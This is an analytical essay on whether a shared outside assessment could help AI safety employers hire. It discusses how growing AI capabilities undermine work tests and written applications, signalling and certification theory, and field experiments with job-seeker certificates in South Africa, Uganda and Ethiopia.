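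### Test lengths and what AI can now do

Employers can no longer make a test too hard for AI just by making it longer. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on tasks with checkable answers. All the assessments that AI safety employers and fellowships use are shorter than that.

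| Assessment | Time a candidate gets |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding screen | 1–1.5 hours |
| Anthropic's performance take-home, second version | 2 hours |
| Arcadia Impact's research proposal | 4 hours |
| Megastream's research engineering take-home | 5 hours |
| Epoch AI's work test | 5–10 hours |
| Neel Nanda's research task | about 12 hours |
| METR's work trial | about 2 days |

The comparison is fairer than it may look. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, explains that a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for someone with little or no background on the project, such as a new hire. Job candidates are in the same position. A model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks will also complete far more than half of two-hour or four-hour tasks.

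*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was about twelve hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Kinniment and colleagues find that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Doubling the length of a test would therefore delay models' ability to complete it by less than four months, while every later candidate would have to spend twice as long on it.

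Models have made slower progress on tasks that call for judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

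A shared assessor would prefer tasks with answers that a computer can check, because these are easy to mark and every employer can trust the marking. But developers train AI models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best on those same tasks. Tasks without clear answers are harder to complete with AI, but experts have to mark them and may disagree.

### Cover letters, applications and the MATS taste test

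Written applications lost much of their value earlier than coding tests did. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for one-off tasks with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

Before language models became common, a one-standard-deviation increase in how closely a proposal was tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and proposals stopped predicting whether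 the person hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the most closely tailored tended to take the least effort.

Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before, but without the proposals. In that simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These changes are simulated rather than observed, and they depend on the model's estimate of who was able. The simulation also suggests that workers' reputations on the site were a poor substitute for the proposals, because workers' visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

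Employers in the simulation lost almost nothing overall, because they paid lower wages to the weaker workers they hired. A safety organisation can't make up for a poor researcher by paying less, so it has more reason than those employers to look for a replacement signal.

MATS tries to keep written applications informative by restricting the use of language models. Its *Frequently asked questions* says that language models may not write any part of an application unless a particular test or form permits it, and that MATS monitors for their use and may disqualify applicants for it. For its tenth cohort, MATS itself used one language model to filter out the weakest applications and others to score the rest against written criteria.

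The research-taste test from that cohort shows how hard such a rule is to apply. The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI on it averaged 64.2, about the same as the top band (64.4) and far above the band below (53.2). MATS concludes that mentors disregarded the flagged applicants' scores, and mentors ranked only three of the 24. But those three stayed in contention for a place, so a flag did not automatically disqualify an applicant.

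These numbers are also evidence that tests of judgement are vulnerable to AI. People who apparently had an AI write their answers did as well as the best of the other test-takers. Some of those top scorers may also have used AI without being caught, and markers may have been more suspicious of polished answers, which would raise the flagged group's average. MATS does not explain how it decided who had cheated. An employer that received only the scores could not have told the two groups apart.

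### What each remedy would cost a shared assessor

Supervision is the most direct way to prevent AI help, and testing in person also prevents most crude impersonation. A shared assessor could spread the cost of test rooms over many candidates and employers. But applicants live all over the world, and those far from a test centre would have to travel or accept supervision by webcam, which is hard to recommend for anything important given the FBI's findings. Supervision also restricts an assessor to short tasks, such as a two-hour coding exercise, and rules out longer ones like Neel Nanda's 12-hour research task.

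Allowing AI removes the need to police it and brings the test closer to the job, but it creates a different unfairness, because candidates who could afford more computing power would outscore equally able ones who couldn't. In Hume's trials on the performance task, Claude Opus 4.5's solution took 1,790 cycles after a casual session and 1,487 after eleven and a half hours in a more elaborate setup. Being able to pay for such a setup is a form of Frankel and Kartik's gaming skill. An assessor could give everyone the same model and budget, but would still have to recalibrate the test whenever a stronger model came out, and scores from before and after would not be comparable.

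That last difficulty is worse for a shared assessor than for Anthropic. Anthropic needs a score to stay valid only for the few weeks until it makes a decision. A shared score saves effort only if candidates can reuse it, perhaps for a year, and the second version of Anthropic's take-home test did not last that long. Each result would at least have to include the date, the version of the test, which AI tools the assessor allowed, and whether anyone supervised. An employer could then discount a score from an unsupervised test that the models of the time could already pass.

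New questions protect against leaks and memorised answers, but writing them takes more work as the number of candidates grows. If one person in a hundred posts the task they were given, a task has an 82% chance of still being secret after 20 people have seen it, but only a 13% chance after 200. An assessor that tested 1,000 people a year and showed each task to 20 of them would need 50 tasks. If each took two weeks to write, as Hume's original did, they would take one designer about two years. AI can speed this up, and Claude implemented one of Hume's later problems in under a day, but somebody still has to test each task on people to confirm that it is as hard as the others. New questions also don't stop candidates from giving them to an AI.

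In a live follow-up, candidates explain their work and extend it while an expert watches. This is a good check on whether they did the thinking themselves, because someone who submitted an AI's solution without understanding it will struggle to change it. Giving 1,000 candidates half an hour each would take 500 hours of expert time, and the experts are the overworked senior researchers the assessment is supposed to relieve. Following up only the top tenth would take 50 hours and cover the scores that matter most to employers.

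The lab could also do the follow-up itself. If the assessor passed on the candidate's work along with the score, the lab could begin its technical interview by discussing that work, and compare the person on the video call with the photograph from the test. This would take a few minutes of an interview the lab already holds. The lab could then use the outside score in place of its initial screening, but would have to keep the interview.

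## When an employer gains by believing an outside assessor

A genuine score that is hard to fake helps an employer only if it leads to better hiring decisions, or equally good ones with less work. Economists developed most of the theory about this, usually with school degrees or certified products in mind.

### Credentials that inform because of what they cost

Employers can learn something about workers from a credential even if the workers learned nothing by earning it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed this with a model of two groups of workers whom employers can't tell apart. Able workers produce 2 each and less able workers produce 1. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker only 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everybody else. The table shows what happens if the required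 amount is 1.5 units.

| Worker | Cost of the credential | Pay minus cost with it | Pay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Less able | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only able workers gain from the credential, so only they get it, and employers who took it as a sign of ability turn out to be right. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. Below 1, less able workers would get the credential too, and above 2 nobody would.

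This works only because able people can earn the credential more easily. A finished research project shows ability if a strong researcher needs three weeks for it and a weak one needs three months. BlueDot's 30-hour course takes everyone about the same time, so completing it reveals little about ability. It can still show motivation, because spending 30 hours on AI risk is harder for someone who finds the subject dull.

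AI tools can remove the difference in cost between more and less able workers. If a tool halved the cost of education for both groups in the example, less able workers would also get the 1.5-unit credential. Employers could separate the groups again by asking for between 2 and 4 units. But if the tool made the cost equal, no requirement would separate them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the freelance site where AI had made written proposals less informative. After the site introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between how well a cover letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. Employers relied more on work histories instead, which are little help to a newcomer.

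Employers can learn from a direct test of ability, such as a work test, even if every candidate spends the same four hours on it, because able candidates get more done in that time. An assessor therefore doesn't need to make its test expensive or unpleasant. A high fee might discourage people who expect to fail, but it would also exclude good candidates who can't afford it.

Employers could also draw the wrong conclusion about people without a score. Spence points out that if some kinds of applicant never appear in a job market, employers get no evidence that could correct their beliefs about those applicants. If AI safety employers stopped hiring people without a score, they would never discover that some of those people were excellent.

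### Signals that applicants can send only a few times

Applicants to American medical residencies can tell a limited number of programmes that they are especially interested. Saying so takes little effort, but the limit makes it believable because each signal sent to one programme leaves one fewer for the others, so applicants have a reason to choose carefully. The American Economic Association offers something similar to economists looking for jobs. According to its *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market*, each candidate can send private signals to at most two employers.

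In *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties*, Rosenblatt, LaFemina and colleagues examined the 2022 residency applications. Applicants could send three preference signals in dermatology and five in internal medicine or general surgery. At the median programme, the chance of an interview was 6% without a signal and 38% with one in dermatology, 10% and 30% in internal medicine, and 10% and 25% in surgery. Signals still made a difference after the researchers adjusted for exam scores.

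The effect of sending no signal seems to depend on how many signals applicants can send. The table combines the number of signals allowed in 2024–25, as listed by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), with median interview rates for MD applicants a year later, from AAMC's *2026 Analysis* (2026). A gold signal shows stronger interest than a silver one.

| Specialty | Signals per applicant | Interview rate with a signal | Interview rate without one |
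|---|---|---|---|
| Child neurology | 3 | 79% | 56% |
| Paediatrics | 5 | 86% | 59% |
| Anaesthesiology | 5 gold, 10 silver | 67% gold, 43% silver | 1% |
| Dermatology | 3 gold, 25 silver | 61% gold, 14% silver | 0% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 30 | 26% | 0% |

These specialties also differ in how competitive they are, and applicants probably send signals where they already have a good chance. Still, a large allowance of signals appears to make signalling an entry requirement. Valadez, Liang and colleagues report in *A Review of Program Signaling Effects, Perceptions, and Trends for Medical Residencies* that just over half of orthopaedics directors interviewed only applicants who had signalled.

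A large allowance of signals can also reduce the number of applications. Application numbers kept rising when urology applicants had five signals each. After the specialty raised the allowance to 30, the average fell from 67.5 applications per person in 2024 to 44.1 in 2026, as Nwogu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Society of Academic Urology*. Interview offers stayed at about 14 per person. But *Inaugural year of preference signaling in IM subspecialty fellowships* found that directors of more advanced medical training valued the signals but didn't think they reduced the work of reviewing applications.

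Rationed signals would let an AI safety employer with 670 applications read those from the keenest people first. An applicant can use a language model to write a hundred tailored applications but not to get extra signals, provided someone checks identities. Weak candidates can send signals as easily as strong ones, though, so employers would still need to test ability.

An assessor could also limit its own recommendations to, say, 20 people a year. It then couldn't be generous to everyone, and employers would know that each person on the list had kept someone else off it.

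### What an outside score adds to the employer's own test

Employers already know something about each applicant, so an outside score is worth only what it adds. Psychologists call this incremental validity. With two scores, the validity of the best weighted combination is:

*R* = √[(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)]

Here *r*₁ is the validity of the employer's own test, *r*₂ is the validity of the outside test, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between applicants' scores on the two tests. Suppose the employer's test has a validity of 0.40 and the outside test has a validity of 0.33. The first figure is the average for job-knowledge tests in the revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues, and the second is the average for work tests.

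| Scores used | Correlation between the two scores | Validity | Expected gain from hiring the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test only | – | 0.40 | 0.70 standard deviations |
| Both tests | 0.825 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Both tests | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Both tests | 0 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

An assessor that copies a lab's coding test will largely repeat the lab's own scores. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.825 (0.33 divided by 0.40), the outside score adds nothing. An assessor can add more by testing something the lab doesn't measure, even if that test is a weaker predictor on its own. The MATS test of research taste seems to do this, though nobody has yet shown that it predicts research performance.

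An employer's process usually includes more than one test, which makes it harder to improve. If a lab's interviews, references and work test together had a validity of 0.55, adding an outside score with a validity of 0.33 and a correlation of 0.5 with the lab's verdict would raise the combined validity by less than 0.01.

An outside assessment that duplicates a lab's own test can still be valuable. If it predicts performance just as well, the lab can drop its own test and make equally good decisions with less work. An assessor therefore has to choose between measuring something new and saving employers time on what they already measure.

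### Hours saved and bad hires

An outside score can also help an employer consider people it doesn't have time to test. Suppose 100 people apply for one job and the employer can mark only 20 work tests. The table uses the same validities as before, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, and assumes that an employer without the outside scores chooses at random which people to test.

| How the employer chooses | Tests it marks | Expected performance of the person hired |
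|---|---|---|
| Own test on 20 random applicants | 20 | 0.75 standard deviations above the average applicant |
| Outside score for all 100, no test of its own | 0 | 0.83 |
| Outside score to pick 20, then its own test | 20 | about 1.0 |
| Own test on all 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The weaker outside test beats the employer's own test here because the best of 100 people is usually better than the best of 20. Using the outside score to decide whom to test gives about the same result as testing everyone, with a fifth of the marking. Real employers choose whom to test by reading CVs. This should work better than choosing at random, but perhaps not much better, because years of experience barely predict performance.

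Dropping those last 20 tests would lower the expected performance of the person hired by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. By Schmidt and Hunter's estimate for professional jobs, that is roughly 9% of an average worker's output, or more than a month's work every year. If marking takes an hour per test, the employer would save 20 hours of senior researchers' time. Their time may be worth several times that of a new hire, but probably not enough to justify the loss.

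Candidates can gain a lot from a shared score even when the employer doesn't. An employer with at least 20 applicants who look ready for the job can hire another if it wrongly rejects one, but the rejected candidate may have to start again elsewhere. Employers therefore care less than candidates do about preventing mistaken rejections, and mainly want an assessment that prevents bad hires.

How much a bad hire matters depends on the employer. If a good hire brings a benefit *B* and a bad one costs *C*, an offer is worthwhile when the chance that the person works out is greater than:

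*C* / (*B* + *C*)

A lab with experienced managers and several teams may be able to move a struggling researcher to work that suits them better. If *C* equals *B*, the lab should want at least a 50% chance of success. In a safety organisation with one senior researcher, a struggling hire also takes supervision away from everyone else. If that makes *C* three times *B*, the organisation should want at least 75%.

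Luck also matters more to a small team. A lab that hires 100 people from the top tenth of scores on an average work test can plan for about 27 of them to perform worse than the average applicant, but a small organisation making its only hire of the year faces a 27% chance that this one person will. Small teams may therefore gain the most from having someone else narrow the field and still have the best reason to insist on their own work trial.

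### Who pays the assessor

An assessor has to charge somebody. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares markets where sellers pay a certifier with markets where buyers do. In hiring, the candidate is the seller and the employer is the buyer.

When sellers pay, only those with good products buy a certificate, so buyers also learn something when a product has none. When buyers pay, they want a check most when they are unsure about a product, so a profit-maximising certifier sets a price that keeps them as unsure as possible. Stahl and Strausz conclude that buyers learn more from certification when sellers pay, and that the certifier also earns more.

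This argument for charging candidates fits AI safety badly. Sellers in the model know how good their products are, but a lawyer or product manager trying to enter the field may have little idea how they compare with other applicants. The model also assumes an honest certifier that charges more than its costs. If a funder subsidised the price below cost, letting employers pay could be better overall. A subsidy would also keep a fee from excluding candidates with little money.

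### Why a monopoly assessor might reveal very little

A single assessor would be convenient because candidates could take one test for all employers. But *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without competitors may earn most by revealing almost nothing. A simple example shows how this can happen.

Suppose candidates' value to employers is spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and only the candidates know their own value. The assessor charges just under $50,000 for a certificate and gives one to everyone who pays, so employers learn nothing from it about who is better than average. If employers assume that a person without a certificate is worth nothing, nearly everyone has to buy one. Employers then pay certified candidates the average value, $50,000, and the assessor takes almost all of it.

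These prices are unrealistic for a hiring test, and the result depends on several assumptions. Stahl and Strausz note that information in Lizzeri's model only changes who gets the money, while in hiring it can also help an employer choose a better person. They add that the certifier would do best by revealing everything if it could charge a different price for each result. An assessor could hardly set prices that way in practice, because charging more for a higher score would give it an obvious reason to award one.

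*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies sellers who know only part of the truth about their own product. A certifier can reveal what sellers already believe by offering certificates at different prices, since more confident sellers choose more expensive ones. It can also run tests that produce new information. A monopoly certifier fully reveals sellers' beliefs but restricts testing. If the cheaper certificate came with an informative test, confident sellers would be tempted to choose it and count on a good result, so the certifier would have to offer them a better deal on the expensive one.

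That would be a bad outcome in AI safety, where employers need new evidence about candidates' work much more than a measure of their confidence. A nonprofit assessor could avoid the problem, since the models assume that the certifier maximises profit. Employers could also support an assessor only if it reports detailed results. Without such a condition, pass/fail certificates are common. *Coarse Grades* cites Underwriters Laboratory, which tests product safety, and says that certifiers of this kind typically keep exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label likewise shows only that an appliance met a standard, while a compulsory American label gives its energy use.

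Another remedy is competition between assessors, which Lizzeri found can lead certifiers to reveal all their information. But candidates who choose their own assessor may prefer the most lenient one. Several assessors would also have to share the candidates in an already small field, so each would have less evidence that its scores predict anything.

### Generous grades and the value of a reputation

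An assessor that depends on candidates' fees has a reason to pass more of them, much as a fellowship has a reason to praise its own graduates. Some candidates might also try to bribe the assessor. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that giving every candidate the same certificate removes the temptation to bribe. But it also removes candidates' incentive to improve.

The usual reason given for believing an assessor is that it wouldn't risk its reputation. Spence argues that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so their signals have to be costly instead. An assessor works in the market every year and loses future income if employers stop believing it. This gives it a reason to be honest, as long as employers can find out fairly quickly when it isn't.

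Employers may be slow to notice that an assessor has become too generous. Suppose 20% of the people it recommends turn out badly when it is honest, and 35% when it is too generous. An employer would need about 60 hires to have a good chance of telling the difference, which would take six years at ten hires a year through the assessor. Six such employers could do it in one year by pooling their results.

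An employer that keeps its own interview can notice a dishonest assessor sooner, because it will meet highly rated candidates who can't explain their work. Using the assessor only for a first screen therefore helps keep it honest and limits the damage when it isn't. Reputation alone has failed to keep assessors honest in larger markets. Celik and Strausz mention the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron.

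### What happens when rivals see the same score

Even an honest and accurate score can be a poor investment for the employer that pays for it. In Spence's example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. Suppose half the workers are able and nobody has a credential, so employers offer everyone the average of 1.5. A lab that privately discovers an able worker can hire that person for slightly more than 1.5 and gain nearly 0.5. If every lab sees the same test result, they bid the worker's pay up to 2, and the lab that paid for the test gains nothing from it.

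In two models, informative signals benefit workers but do not reliably benefit employers. When Galdin and Silbert removed informative proposals from their simulated freelance market, wages fell by 5% and workers' total benefit fell by 4%, while employers' benefit rose slightly. *Signaling preferences in matching (2010)*, a theoretical study of rationed signals, found that they make workers better off but could help or hurt employers. Field trials, by contrast, have measured what certificates do for actual job seekers. If the models are right, candidates or a charitable funder have a clearer reason than employers to pay for an assessment.

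Employers could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay. If an assessment cost $1 million a year and saved ten employers $300,000 each, it would save them $3 million in total, but no employer would fund it alone. Each could also avoid paying its share by staying out and asking candidates for their scores. The assessor could show results only to paying members, but candidates who own their results could still pass them on.

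Finalists who narrowly miss an offer are a partial exception. A lab that has decided not to hire someone has already paid for the assessment and loses little by telling others that the person reached the final round. It might still hesitate if it hoped to hire that person a year later.

### Would labs use a shared score anyway?

Competition gives a lab more reason to avoid paying for an assessment than to ignore the results. Suppose a funder has paid for the assessment and candidates bring their results with them. If one lab ignores the results, its rivals can still use them. That lab then has to do more testing itself and may lose good candidates to a rival that makes an offer sooner. A lab can benefit from the results without cooperating or sharing information with other labs.

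Labs also have little to lose by sharing basic tests. A coding score doesn't reveal a lab's research plans, and labs would still compete on pay, projects and culture. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI already use a common task to choose people for Megastream. A lab that cares about safety across the industry might see some benefit in a rival hiring a good safety researcher.

The case that a lab gains little from an outside assessment is strongest for the people labs most want to find. Anthropic discovered new graduates through its performance engineering test. If a public leaderboard had ranked them at the top, other labs would have contacted them too. Candidates with a strong reference from inside a lab may also never take the shared test, because they don't need it. A lab could then reasonably expect to find most of its best hires in other ways and put little effort into using the scores.

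This problem is harder for small safety organisations. They stand to save the most time, but a public score could lead labs to their best applicants, and few nonprofits can match a lab's pay. They might prefer a system that shows results only to the employers a candidate has applied to.

Rivalry between labs would do the most damage after the hire, when an assessor needs employers to report how well people did so that it can check whether its scores predict performance. Those reports would identify a lab's best new researchers, and a rival's recruiters would want that information. The assessor could keep individual ratings confidential and publish only combined results, but the labs would have to trust it with the reports before they had any proof that its test worked.

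## Experiments that gave job seekers outside certificates

Several teams of economists have tested whether employers respond to outside assessments by giving certificates to some job seekers and not to others. Three of these trials took place in Africa, among young people looking for entry-level work, and certificates raised pay in all three. Higher pay alone doesn't show that employers trusted the assessor, because pay can also rise when candidates learn what they are good at and look for different jobs, or when people with certificates take jobs that others would have got.

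### Results that candidates could show, and results only they could see

In *Job Search and Hiring with Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills* (2022), Carranza, Garlick and colleagues separated the effect of what employers learn from the effect of what candidates learn. They worked with Harambee, a South African organisation that tests young job seekers and matches them to employers. In Johannesburg, 6,891 people took six supervised tests, including tests of numeracy, communication and reasoning.

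On some days, everyone who took the tests got a public certificate. It showed their name, their national identity number, the logos of Harambee and the World Bank, and whether they had scored in the top, middle or bottom third on each test. On other days, people got a private version, which gave the same results on a plain sheet with no name or logo. A control group learned nothing about their results. The researchers phoned everyone three to four months later and reached 96% of them.

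| Outcome | Control group | Change with private results | Change with public certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests on which people knew which third they were in | 39% | +12 points | +16 points |
| Looked mainly for jobs that use their best skill | 16% | +5 points | +5 points |
| Used the results in at least one application | – | 29% did | 70% did |
| Had a job | 31% | +1 point (could be chance) | +5 points |
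| Weekly earnings | 159 rand | +16% | +34% |

Both groups learned about themselves and changed their job search to a similar degree, but only the public certificate clearly raised employment. The most likely reason is that employers believed it. None of the 15 hiring managers interviewed beforehand would have found the private version credible.

Employers also seem to have cared about the scores. A small group of 254 people received certificates with the logos and their names but no scores. On a combined index of employment, pay and contracts, they gained 0.03 standard deviations, which could be chance, compared with 0.12 for people whose certificates showed scores. This is discouraging for certificates that only show someone completed an AI safety course.

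The private results raised earnings by 16% without clearly raising employment, and the gain came from people who never showed the sheet to an employer. Carranza and colleagues are cautious about this finding, but it suggests that people who knew their strengths found or accepted better-paid work. Many had misjudged themselves. On the three tests where the researchers asked candidates to guess their results, 22% overrated themselves every time and only 1% underrated themselves every time.

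An AI safety assessor could offer this benefit even if every lab ignored its scores. Career changers could learn how strong their skills are before spending months on applications. The feedback might not reduce the number of applications they send, though. In Johannesburg, certificates changed which jobs people looked for but had no measurable effect on how many applications they sent, although the survey may have come too late to detect an early change.

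### What employers do with a certificate

To test employers' reactions directly, Carranza and colleagues also sent real candidates' CVs to 998 advertised vacancies, four to each, and randomly chose which CVs had a public certificate attached. A CV that was the only one of the four with a certificate had about a 9.7% chance of getting an interview, compared with 8.7% for a CV without one. This small rise was only borderline statistically significant.

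In *Screening and Signalling Non-Cognitive Skills*, Bassi and Nansamba (2021) tested certificates at the interview stage in Uganda. They arranged more than 1,200 real job interviews between 787 trainees from vocational colleges and 422 small firms, such as hairdressers and garages. The trainees had been graded from A to E on five qualities that managers find hard to observe, including trustworthiness, creativity and communication. In a random half of the interviews, both sides saw a certificate showing the grades. Because the researchers chose who met whom, any change in the manager's opinion came from the certificate and not from trainees searching for jobs differently.

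Managers raised their opinion of the stronger trainees, but this effect came from the more able managers, who ran more profitable firms. Over the next two years, people with certificates were no more likely to have a job, but those who worked earned 11% more and were more likely to work for the better managers. An outside assessment may therefore be most useful to employers who already judge people well but lack the information it contains. That is mildly encouraging for labs, although Anthropic's final round may already provide information that a garage owner wouldn't have.

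The trainees knew beforehand that employers might see their grades, and those who volunteered had better personality scores than those who didn't. Managers expected little of vocational graduates, so most of the certificates showed better results than they expected. An AI safety assessor would probably attract confident candidates too, but employers who already expect MATS applicants to be strong would have less reason to raise their opinions.

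Employers in these trials also had some reason to trust the assessor. Harambee was well known, and companies had already paid it to screen roughly 160,000 people with the same tests. In Ethiopia, the School of Commerce at Addis Ababa University issued the certificates. About 40% of local firms surveyed knew of its staff-selection services, and 80% of those trusted them. A new AI safety assessor would start without this history, and might find it easier to sell tests to individual employers first and give candidates certificates later.

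Carranza and colleagues asked the people responsible for hiring at 69 Johannesburg workplaces, mostly shops, how much they would pay for three months' access to a candidate database with test scores, compared with the same database without them. About two-thirds would pay something. The average offer, including those who would pay nothing, was 1,161 rand, a little over two weeks' pay for an employed candidate.

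### How long the benefit lasts

The Ethiopian trial followed people for the longest time. Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymity or Distance?*, studied 3,052 people in Addis Ababa aged 18 to 29 who had finished secondary school and had no permanent job. One group was invited to a two-day workshop, which offered training in CVs, application letters and interviews. Participants also took tests of reasoning, mathematics and language, and a work test that included taking minutes at a meeting and entering data under a time limit. Another group got bus fares to the city centre, where most vacancies were advertised, and a control group got neither.

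Eight months later, people invited to the workshop were no more likely than the control group to have a job, but about 19% had a permanent job, compared with 12% of the control group. After four years they earned 25% more, while the bus fares had no lasting benefit. These averages include everyone invited, although only about half attended and collected their certificates.

We can't attribute all of the workshop's effect to the certificates, because it also taught people how to apply. Abebe and colleagues tried to isolate the certificates' effect by comparing people whose scores were just above or below a boundary between grades. Those placed in the higher grade seemed to earn more, but the estimate was imprecise.

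People from the workshop stayed in their jobs longer, and their skills matched the work better. A score could therefore matter long after it has gone out of date, if it helps someone get a first job that suits them. This suggests that an assessor in AI safety should follow people for years rather than count offers after six months. Abebe and colleagues would have found no significant effect on pay if they had stopped at eight months.

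### Vouching for people through paid work

An outsider can also assess people by employing them. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and publicly evaluated them, some in detail and some briefly. Being hired improved workers' later employment, and a detailed evaluation improved it further. Ordinary employers have little reason to hire and publicly evaluate newcomers, since rivals can read the evaluations too.

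This experiment was more like a fellowship than an exam, because the workers produced something and later employers could read an account of it from someone who had paid for it. The extra detail was valuable, which also supports AI safety employers' request for structured mentor evaluations.

Outsourcing agencies can also vouch for workers. In 2016 the economists Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas reported that newcomers to an online freelance market found work more easily, and at higher wages, if they belonged to an agency. The advantage shrank once good independent workers had built up public ratings. Agencies choose their members, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, it suggests that an outside endorsement helps most before someone has a public record, so a researcher with two well-known papers probably doesn't need one.

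Sometimes employers only need to hear about a candidate. In *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012), an online marketplace used an algorithm to recommend candidates to some employers, which raised the share of vacancies filled by nearly 17% in one group. Those employers relied on the recommendations only to find candidates, which is the lowest level of reliance.

### Who loses when others have certificates

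In the Johannesburg trial with CVs, the advantage of a certificate disappeared when three of the four applications an employer received had one. The applications with certificates were then slightly less likely to lead to an interview than those without, though the difference could be chance. Employers invited about 9% of applicants to interview whether one or three of the applications had a certificate.

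The certificates may still have helped employers choose better people. Carranza and colleagues saw only the invitations, so they don't know who would have got the jobs or how well those people would have done them.

In the main trial, displacement was almost impossible to detect. The researchers gave public certificates to 2,247 people in a metropolitan area of about eight million, so certified candidates rarely competed with each other or with the control group. In AI safety, however, largely the same people compete for few places. A successful shared assessment would cover much of the field, and a candidate who rose up an employer's list would usually push someone else down it. Any gain to the field would have to come from better matches, less time spent on testing, or filling vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty.

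How an assessor reports its results affects which candidates lose out. In Johannesburg, people with high overall scores gained no more from certificates than people with low ones. This may be because 64% of candidates had at least one result in the top third and one in the bottom third, and employers disagreed about which skill they wanted most, so certificates could help different people get different jobs. A single total would give every employer the same ranking, with clearer losers at the bottom. Separate scores would probably do less harm in AI safety too, because MATS mentors' preferences vary so much.

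Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Soft Skill Certification Raise Vacancy-Filling Rates and Employment in Ethiopia?* describes a newer trial in Addis Ababa that covers 1,250 vacancies as well as 2,500 job seekers. The vacancies are for accountants, secretaries, marketing officers and human resources managers. One group gets recommendations about where to apply but no certificates, which should help separate the value of a recommendation from the value of a certificate.

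### When managers overrule the score

Employers who receive a score still have to decide what to do when they disagree with it. In 2018 the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of 15 companies that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, but the more often they did so, the sooner their hires left, even among managers with similar applicants to choose from. Managers seem to have overruled the test because of error or bias more often than because they had noticed something it missed.

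The jobs in this study are too different from AI safety jobs for its results to justify deferring to an outside assessor's scores. A company that hires thousands of service workers can check its test against thousands of careers. Nobody has comparable data on safety researchers, and a mentor who has supervised someone for three months knows far more about them than a manager does after a short interview. The study better supports writing down each disagreement. A lab that recorded the outside score, its own verdict and how the person later performed could learn whose judgement was better for its own jobs.

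### How far the results carry to AI safety hiring

Certificates helped most where employers had little other information about candidates. Carranza and colleagues estimated each person's chance of having a job without a certificate, and found that certificates raised employment by 7.6 percentage points less for the half with better chances. Since the average effect was about five points, that implies a gain of roughly nine points for the half with worse chances and only one or two for the others. In Ethiopia, control-group members who had held a permanent job before the study earned 34% more than those who hadn't, but there was no such gap among people invited to the workshop.

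Applicants who reach a lab's final round have far more evidence in their favour than either group, so a certificate would add little. The trials are more relevant to the first screen, and to people whose experience an AI safety employer can't interpret. Even there, the one-point rise in interviews in Johannesburg suggests the effect could be small.

The certificates would also need to change. If most serious applicants for a research job come in the top third of all test-takers, employers can't use results reported in thirds to tell them apart. The Ethiopian certificates gave everyone in the bottom half the same grade and divided the top half into tenths, which is a better design for a field that rejects nearly everyone.

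Candidates in these trials had little chance to game the tests. Harambee's recruitment didn't explicitly mention the assessments, and no established business sold the answers. A permanent AI safety test would face coaching, leaks and AI help from its first year, so its scores would probably be less informative to employers than the trial certificates were.

Because AI labs pay well, a bad hire costs them far more than it costs a shop, so they can afford a much longer and more accurate assessment than Harambee's. But they can also afford to run that assessment themselves. Small safety organisations usually can't, which makes them more like the firms in these trials.

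An assessor could repeat the Johannesburg experiment in AI safety at little cost. With candidates' and employers' consent, it could attach scores to a random half of applications and compare how many interviews each half leads to. If scores doubled the interview rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 applications in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Johannesburg would take many thousands.

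## Attempts to share screening between employers

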